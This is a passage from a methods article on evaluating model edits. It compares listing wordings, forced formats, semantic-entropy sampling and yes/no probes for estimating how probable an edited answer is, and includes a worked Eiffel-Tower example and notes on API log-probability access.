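| Fine-tuning | distribution | 0.81 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| GRACE | one answer | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| GRACE | distribution | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| SoftEdit | distribution | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

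Ordinary fine-tuning has almost perfect accuracy with either target, because any answer that people gave counts as correct. Only a comparison with the target distribution shows that training on one answer left little probability for the others. An evaluator who checked one of those other answers would find a small probability even though the edit had worked as intended.

When GRACE was given a distribution as its target, it matched that distribution as well as SoftEdit did, but the model wrote an acceptable answer only 35% of the time. The match score uses the first token's probability and then checks the rest of the answer under teacher forcing. GRACE may therefore have set the first token's probability correctly without enabling the model to finish the answer by itself.

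Qiu and colleagues also tried standard corrections that apply the same adjustment to every question, such as changing the temperature, but these did not help. A different temperature makes a distribution sharper or flatter, but it can't change which of two answers is more probable. Each edit also needed a different correction.

### Confidence in probabilities and confidence in words

A model can also express uncertainty in words. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a model that is 80% sure that Beyoncé's latest album is "Cowboy Carter". The model could give the title a probability of 0.80, or it could give a probability of 1 to the title followed by the words "I am 80% sure of it".

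An edit may change the probability of a model's answer without changing the confidence the model states. Suppose the model answers a question with a title, and we want to raise its confidence to 95%. If we raise the probability of the title to 0.95, the model may still add that it is only 80% sure. If we instead train it to always write the title followed by a statement of its confidence, the title's probability becomes 1, because every reply begins with the title. Anyone who looked only at that probability would think the model was certain.

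Hase and colleagues don't think researchers can avoid the problem by always using the same measure, because nobody knows which of the two better reflects what a given model has learned. Training on human preferences encourages models to express doubt in words, or not at all, and can make their token probabilities less calibrated. Dixon compared the two measures on economic and financial text, and probabilities derived from phrases did better than the percentages the models printed. Neither study shows which measure would be more reliable after an edit.

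### Comparing an edit with Bayesian reasoning

New information about one fact should often change the probability of another. If we learn that someone studied at a school of architecture, they are more likely to be an architect, but not certain to be one. For real facts, it is hard to say how much more likely, so Hase and colleagues built an artificial world where they could calculate the answer.

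They generated a training text of 204 million tokens about 100,000 facts, mostly drawn from the database Wikidata, and made some facts depend on others. A person's occupation, for instance, depended on where that person had studied. They trained a small model with 83 million weights on the text and compared it with a Bayesian model, which calculates probabilities by counting the evidence. For a fact with no dependencies, the Bayesian probability of an object o is

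P(o) = (1 + count of o) / Σ (1 + count of each object)

An edit counts as extra observations of the new fact. Suppose the text links a person to three possible schools 8, 1 and 0 times. With one added to each count, the third school starts with a probability of 1/12. To raise it to 0.95, the edit must count as 208 observations, since (1 + 208)/(12 + 208) = 0.95. If 40% of that school's students become politicians, compared with 2% at the other two, the probability that the person is a politician should then be 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.38. A model that gave this occupation a probability of 0.95 would be overconfident, even though the edit had the right strength.

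The researchers created 5,000 test cases and made the edits by fine-tuning a small set of added weights. Across all cases, accuracy on dependent facts fell from 0.93 to 0.76. The next table covers only cases where the edit should have changed the answer to a dependent fact. Accuracy is how often the model chose the same answer as the Bayesian model, and the error is the average gap between the two models' probabilities.

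| Fact tested | Accuracy before and after | Error before and after |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 0.90, 1.00 | 0.20, 0.04 |
| A dependent fact about the same subject | 0.97, 0.01 | 0.34, 0.59 |
| The edited relation for another subject | 0.91, 0.90 | 0.21, 0.20 |
| The dependent relation for another subject | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.34, 0.34 |

The correct answer had changed and the model seems to have kept the old one, so the fall from 0.97 to 0.01 probably doesn't mean that the edit erased what the model knew. In one case, changing where a woman had studied should have made "politician" her most likely occupation instead of "Hollywood producer", but the model did not make this change. Competition between wordings is unlikely to explain such errors, because the sentences follow a fixed formal language.

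Even before the edits, the model chose the right answer for 97% of the dependent facts, but the probabilities it gave those answers were off by 0.34 on average. The model was tiny, and Hase and colleagues note that a larger one might handle edits better, so the exact numbers may not carry over to current models.

The edited model also gave inconsistent probabilities to different wordings of the same fact. A statement and the claim that the statement is true should be equally probable. Averaged over all edits, the gap between the two probabilities grew from 0.40 to 0.52. Much of this problem existed before the edits, since the model had memorised sentences with "true", "not" and "or", apparently without learning what those words mean.

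## How can the probability of an answer in any wording be measured?

There are four main ways to measure how probable an answer is when any wording of it counts. The examples below show how each could test the edit that makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

| Method | What the model reads | What the researcher measures |
|---|---|---|
| Listing wordings | "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" | The total probability of " Rome", " Roma" and other listed strings |
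| Fixing the format | "Which city is the Eiffel Tower in? A. Paris B. Rome. Reply with one letter." | The probability of "B" |
| Sampling answers | "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" | The share of continuations that mean Rome |
| Asking yes or no | "Is the Eiffel Tower in Rome? Answer yes or no." | The probability of "Yes" |

Listing and sampling keep the original prompt, so they measure what the model would write after it. The other two methods use a different prompt, and an edit that works on one prompt may fail on another.

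### Listing wordings and adding them up

The researcher lists as many wordings of the answer "Rome" as possible, removes any that begin with another wording on the list, and sets a rule for where an answer ends. A program then adds up the probabilities of the remaining wordings. This method takes one short run of the model per wording and has no sampling error.

If every string on the list expresses the answer, the total is a lower bound on the class probability, because any missing wording could only add to it. A list can easily miss some wordings. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of a question whose expected answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation", to which a model may reply "the FBI", "F.B.I." or "the Federal Bureau of Investigations". Sampling a few dozen replies before making the list is a good way to find such wordings.

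Listing the wordings of Paris as well gives an upper limit, in the same way as the single string " Paris" did earlier.

Adding up the probabilities of first tokens is quicker, but the total is no longer a lower bound, because a first token can also begin a different answer. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had language models predict how people would answer political surveys. For a question about the 2016 US election, they added up the probabilities of tokens such as "Don", "donald" and "Tru" for Donald Trump. But "Tru" could also begin "Truthfully, I didn't vote".

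### Fixing the format of the answer

A researcher can also use instructions, an example or a list of lettered choices to make the model answer in one predictable form, so that a single string has nearly all of the answer's probability. This takes only one run of the model per prompt, but the format can change the answer.

Instructions alone are unreliable. Cappelletti and colleagues compared them with writing the start of the reply for the model. On MMLU, instructions raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy from 33.9% to 70.2%, almost as much as writing the start of the reply did. But instructions lowered Mistral-Nemo-12B's accuracy from 65.1% to 58.1%, and on ARC-Easy they lowered the accuracy of six of the eight models by 12 to 30 points.

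An example in the prompt can bias the result. *My Answer is C* tested chat models on opinion questions with lettered options. When the prompt included an example question with the answer "C", the first-token probabilities of the largest Llama 2 model favoured "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% with a strict instruction and no example. The written answers were spread more evenly over the options, so the example had mainly changed the first token. Examples in a test of the Eiffel Tower edit should therefore avoid both Rome and Paris.

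With lettered choices, a model puts almost all of its probability on the listed answers (a high PMA), but it only has to recognise the right answer, not produce it. The options alone can also reveal the answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a model with 4 billion weights to pick the right option without seeing the question. It was right 83% of the time on a version of TruthfulQA with two options per question, and 39% of the time on MMLU, which has four.

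Offering "Rome" as an option for the Eiffel Tower's location suggests an answer the model might never have given by itself. Many models also favour particular letters, so the researcher should run the test with Rome as A and again with Rome as B.

Software can also forbid every output except the listed answers. It then rescales the remaining probabilities, which can make a small one look large. To avoid this distortion, *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) generated answers in a forced format but computed their probabilities in a separate run without the restriction.

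Forced formats make answers more consistent. Ahnert and colleagues changed the order and labelling of the options and measured how often a model still gave the same answer, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For models with 32 to 70 billion weights, consistency was 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.74 with a forced choice. It was 0.76 when the model answered freely and then classified its own answer, so a researcher can get as much consistency without restricting the first answer.

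### When the first token and the text disagree

Several of these shortcuts assume that the first token shows which answer the model will give. *My Answer is C* tested this on six chat models from 2023 by comparing the most probable option letter at the start of the reply with the option given in the full reply. On 414 opinion questions, the two differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest.

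The text answers and first-token answers also differed on MMLU, where the questions have right answers. The smallest Llama 2 model had a mismatch rate of 51.4%. Its accuracy was 41.0% when the researchers marked the text and 34.9% when they used the first token. For Mixtral, a larger model from another company, the mismatch rate was 9.0% and the accuracies were almost equal.

First-token probabilities can also make a model look better than its written answers would. The smallest Llama 2 model refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject, so its written answers scored zero. Its first-token probabilities still favoured some option on each question and scored much higher. Someone who looked only at those probabilities would have missed the refusals.

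A follow-up study, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that when the two measures disagree, the written answers are also more stable under small changes to the prompt.

Such disagreements also occur in newer models. *Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six open models from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mixtral families use the right pronouns for a person. One test checked which pronoun made a given sentence most probable, and the other checked the first pronoun the model wrote when continuing a text. The results conflicted in 20.2% of cases.

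Part of that conflict is probably due to chance, because the researchers sampled the continuations. Suppose a model gives "they" a probability of 0.7 and "she" 0.3. The probability test will always choose "they", but about three in ten continuations will contain "she", even though both tests use the same probabilities. A fair comparison would sample many continuations instead of one and measure how often each word appears.

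*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) tested whether the two measures moved in the same direction. They agreed in all six comparisons that varied the content of a stated reason, but disagreed in four of the six that varied its location. So even the sign of an effect can depend on whether a researcher measures the probabilities or examines the text.

### Sampling answers and grouping them by meaning

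The most direct method is to let the model answer many times and count how many answers mean Rome. The count includes wordings that nobody listed and answers that come late in a sentence.

The best-known version of this method is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced to measure how uncertain a model is about the meaning of its answer. It has three steps:

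1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Add up the probabilities in each group and compute the entropy of the totals.

If P(C) is the total for group C, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ P(C) × log P(C)

with the sum running over all groups. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of France. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two gives totals of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of only 0.33, because the model is fairly sure of its answer and varies mainly in how it words it.

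Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to find questions on which a model makes up arbitrary answers. They tested it on 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten sampled answers per question. If we pick one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, semantic entropy is higher for the wrong one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy without grouping.

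Testing an edit requires the probability of each group of answers, not the semantic entropy, because entropy doesn't show which group is more likely. A model that puts the tower in Rome nine times out of ten has the same semantic entropy as one that puts it in Paris nine times out of ten.

Farquhar and colleagues estimate these probabilities in two ways. Their main version adds up the length-normalised probabilities in each group and rescales the totals to sum to one, so the results don't measure how often a user would see each answer. Their discrete version uses the share of samples in each group, which does estimate that frequency and needs no token probabilities.

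The sampling settings also affect the estimate. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 from the 50 most probable tokens, with a top-p threshold of 0.9. A researcher looking for a class probability of a few per cent should turn off these limits, unless the model will also run with them for users.

Sampling requires more work than listing, because it may take hundreds of samples for an improbable answer to appear even once, and a person or program has to check every reply.

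### How to tell whether two answers mean the same

Kuhn and colleagues counted two answers as equivalent if each entails the other, meaning that if either one is true, so is the other. They put the question in front of each answer, because "Paris" by itself is not a claim, and used a small model trained to classify pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither. On 300 answers they labelled by hand, the model was right 92.7% of the time for one set of questions and 95.5% for another.

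Requiring entailment in both directions often separates answers that a person would group together. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when a television service was launched. "1 October 1998" entails "1998", but not the reverse, so the method treated the model as uncertain. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), several replies correctly gave Canberra as the capital of Australia but added different invented details. The entropy was close to its maximum, although almost all the replies agreed on the city. The researchers solved this by extracting a short answer from each reply before grouping.

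In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) tested three common ways to compare answers, using 1,000 pairs of answers for each kind of difficulty. The examples below illustrate the pairs. A good method would score near 1 when the answers match and near 0 when they don't.

| Pair | Same answer? | Method | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." | Yes | Entailment model | 0.29 |
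| "The capital of France is Paris." and "Paris" | Yes | Entailment model | 0.27 |
| A correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | No | General-purpose text similarity | 0.91 |
| "Paris is the capital." and "Madrid is the capital." | No | Similarity of the language model's activations | 0.87 |

Hoche and colleagues chose pairs that were likely to be difficult, whereas many pairs in an ordinary sample are easy. This may explain why the entailment scores are lower than the 92.7% that Kuhn and colleagues report. Hoche and colleagues then trained a model specifically to compare answers to the same question. Using it improved the detection of wrong answers in 120 of 126 tests.

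Other evaluations also found frequent mistakes:

- In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), several grouping methods agreed with human grouping on 79% to 89% of pairs.
- In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), language models scored how far five replies agreed with each other. They gave exactly the same score as human annotators for 66% of the lists and were within one point for 91%.
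- In *Anchor and Check* (2026), 8% of 200 pairs that an entailment model had put together were clearly wrong. Replacing exact string matching with this model slightly lowered the detection of wrong answers on two sets of trivia questions.

A researcher testing an edit has an easier task, because they already know the target and original answers. They can compare each reply with those two answers instead of comparing the replies with each other, which can take up to 79,800 comparisons for 400 replies.

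Language models are good at judging whether an answer is correct. Chandak and colleagues found that recent models given a reference answer agreed with human markers about as well as the markers agreed with each other. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), a judge of this kind matched a human on 120 of 124 answers and was right on 195 of 200 constructed test cases. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that judges without a reference tend to accept wrong answers, and that judges relying only on a reference tend to miss right answers that it leaves out.

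The judge's instructions need especially careful wording for edited facts. We should ask where the reply places the tower. If we ask whether the reply is correct, a good judge will reject "Rome", because the real tower is in Paris. Before the main measurement, we should test the judge on difficult cases, such as "Paris, not Rome" or "Rome, Georgia". *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) notes that a judge may confuse close meanings more often than distant ones, so good average accuracy doesn't guarantee good results on these cases.

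Even a low error rate can distort a small probability. Let p be the true share of replies that mean Rome, s the fraction of those that the judge recognises, and f the fraction of other replies that it wrongly counts as Rome. The measured share m is then

m = s × p + f × (1 − p)

With s = 0.97 and f = 0.02, a true share of 0.03 gives a measured share of 0.0485, which is over 60% too high. A true share of 0.60 gives 0.59, so the same judge would be almost exact. If hand-checked replies provide estimates of s and f, the researcher can solve for the true share:

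p = (m − f) / (s − f)

When few replies count as Rome, it is simpler to read all of them.

### Asking yes or no

A yes/no question avoids most problems with wording, since the reply should be one of two short words. The researcher adds up the probabilities of each word's variants, which differ in capitals and spaces, and reports the totals for "yes" and "no". This takes only one run of the model.

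Farquhar and colleagues tested a similar method called P(True). The model samples several answers, then takes them as input along with its most probable answer and classifies the most probable answer as true or false. Its confidence is the probability it assigns to "True". Even with up to 20 solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was worse than semantic entropy at separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring 70% compared with 79%.

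The question supplies the answer, so a model may accept a fact that it would never write. The opposite also happens. After MEMIT edits, Llama 3 wrote nearly all the new facts but labelled some of them false.

Some models also tend to answer "Yes" to any question, so a researcher should ask the same question about Paris and about a city unrelated to the edit. Suppose the probability of "Yes" is 0.70 for Rome, 0.66 for Paris and 0.64 for Oslo. The 0.70 is then very weak evidence about the edit. These probabilities add up to 2.00, which is possible because they come from three separate questions. For the same reason, none of them estimates how often the model would write "Rome".

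Chandak and colleagues compared versions of all these approaches on the answers that a model with 7 billion weights gave to hard mathematics problems. The table shows how well each approach agreed with a reliable marking of the model's written answers, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Choose the option with the highest probability as a continuation | 0.07 |
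| Choose from a list of options | 0.26 |
| Judge each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Written answer, marked by a large model without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Written answer, marked by a small model with a reference answer | 0.97 |

The differences are probably larger for mathematics than for simple facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. A mathematical problem often needs working, which the model can do when it writes freely but not under the first method. Still, the results are a good reason to use written answers as the main measurement and the other methods as additional tests.

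### A worked protocol for the Eiffel Tower edit

A researcher could combine listing and sampling as in this example, which uses invented numbers. The prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", with no space at the end, and the researcher runs every step on both the edited and the unedited model.

The first step is to score a list of wordings. In the edited model, the results for Rome are:

| Wording | Probability |
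|---|---|
| " Rome" | 0.030 |
| " ancient Rome" | 0.025 |
| " Roma" | 0.015 |
| " "Rome" (after a quotation mark) | 0.012 |
| " ROME" | 0.008 |
| Total | 0.090 |

A similar list for Paris totals 0.22 in probability. The two lists leave 0.69 of the probability uncounted, so the class probability of Rome could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.78.

Next, the researcher samples 400 continuations from each model at a temperature of 1, without top-p or other limits, and ends each at the first full stop or after 30 tokens. A judge sorts the continuations by where they place the tower. The researcher checks 100 of the judge's decisions by hand, along with every continuation in the small groups.

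| Continuation | Unedited model | Edited model | 95% interval for edited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome in any wording | 2 (0.5%) | 60 (15%) | 12% to 19% |
| Paris in any wording | 172 (43%) | 100 (25%) | 21% to 29% |
| Another city | 6 (1.5%) | 20 (5%) | 3% to 8% |
| No city | 220 (55%) | 220 (55%) | 50% to 60% |

The intervals come from the Wilson formula, which works better for small shares than simply adding and subtracting two standard errors. For an observed share q in n samples, with z = 1.96, the limits are

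[q + z²/2n ± z × √(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With q = 0.15 and n = 400, they are 0.118 and 0.188.

The string " Rome" had a probability of 0.03, but the answer that the tower is in Rome, in any wording, has an estimated probability of 0.15, five times as much. The edit clearly had an effect, because the unedited model placed the tower in Rome in only 2 of 400 continuations. But Paris is still the more common answer. Of the continuations that name one of the two cities, 37.5% name Rome after the edit, compared with about 1% before it.

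More than half of each model's continuations don't mention a city, so it would be worth repeating the test with a direct question and reporting those results separately.

The samples also show what the list missed. Of the 60 continuations that mean Rome, 36 begin with a listed wording and 24 don't, for example because they start with " the heart of". This suggests a more precise estimate. The listed wordings have a known probability of 0.09, so only the rest has to come from sampling:

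0.09 + 24/400 = 0.15

The estimate is the same, but the 95% interval narrows to about 13% to 18%, because chance now affects only the unlisted wordings. This works only if the listed strings nearly always mean the right city. The researcher can check this in the 36 continuations that begin with a listed string.

For someone else to repeat the measurement, the report of it should include:

- the exact prompt, with any chat formatting, and whether it ends in a space or a line break
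- every listed wording and its probability, for both the target and the original answer
- the rule for where an answer ends
- the temperature, any limits on sampling, the number of samples and their maximum length
- the judge's instructions and its error rate on the replies checked by hand
- the uncounted probability, here 0.69, and the share of replies that gave no answer
- the same results for the unedited model

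### What is possible without token probabilities

Anyone who edits a model's weights or activations normally has the model itself, so they can compute every token probability. Outsiders may not be able to get these probabilities when a company has changed a model and lets them use it only through an interface.

These interfaces have become more restrictive in recent years. *MORABLES* (2025) reports that OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens with GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 and several reasoning models (models that write out a chain of thought before they answer) offered none. *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, states that no OpenAI reasoning model has offered log-probabilities since o1-preview.

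Later models are a partial exception. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, on the same forum, users report that GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of each token they wrote if reasoning was switched off, but that requests for several alternative tokens often caused errors. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, one user reports that the list of probabilities came back empty when they forced a structured format.

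Google added log-probabilities to its Gemini models on one of its platforms in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*), but later withdrew them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer asked why the feature no longer worked. The reply was that this was intended and that Gemini 3 models no longer return log-probabilities. Since access can change with each version, it is worth making a test request before planning a study around these numbers.

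A list of the 20 most probable tokens can leave out a token with a probability of 3%. The researcher then knows only that the token's probability is no higher than that of the last token on the list. Any token with a probability above 1/21, or about 4.8%, must be on the list. Otherwise, 20 other tokens would be at least as probable, and the probabilities would add up to more than 100%.

The reported values can also vary between identical requests. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) sent ChatGPT the same request for a quality score five times. The probability of a score of 3 was 90% in one reply and 82% in another. Repeating each request and reporting the spread is therefore safer.

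A researcher without access to token probabilities can still sample answers, or repeat lettered-choice or yes/no questions, and count the replies. But the interface may restrict the sampling settings. According to a user's post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, Claude Opus 4.7 rejects any temperature or top-p value other than the default. Under that restriction, the counts estimate how often users with the default settings will see an answer, and this frequency may differ from the model's underlying probability.

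With reasoning models, sampling is necessary even when token probabilities are available. The probability of " Rome" after one chain of thought applies only to that chain, and another chain might lead to Paris. To estimate the overall probability, the researcher has to average over many chains, which can be done by sampling repeatedly and counting the final answers.
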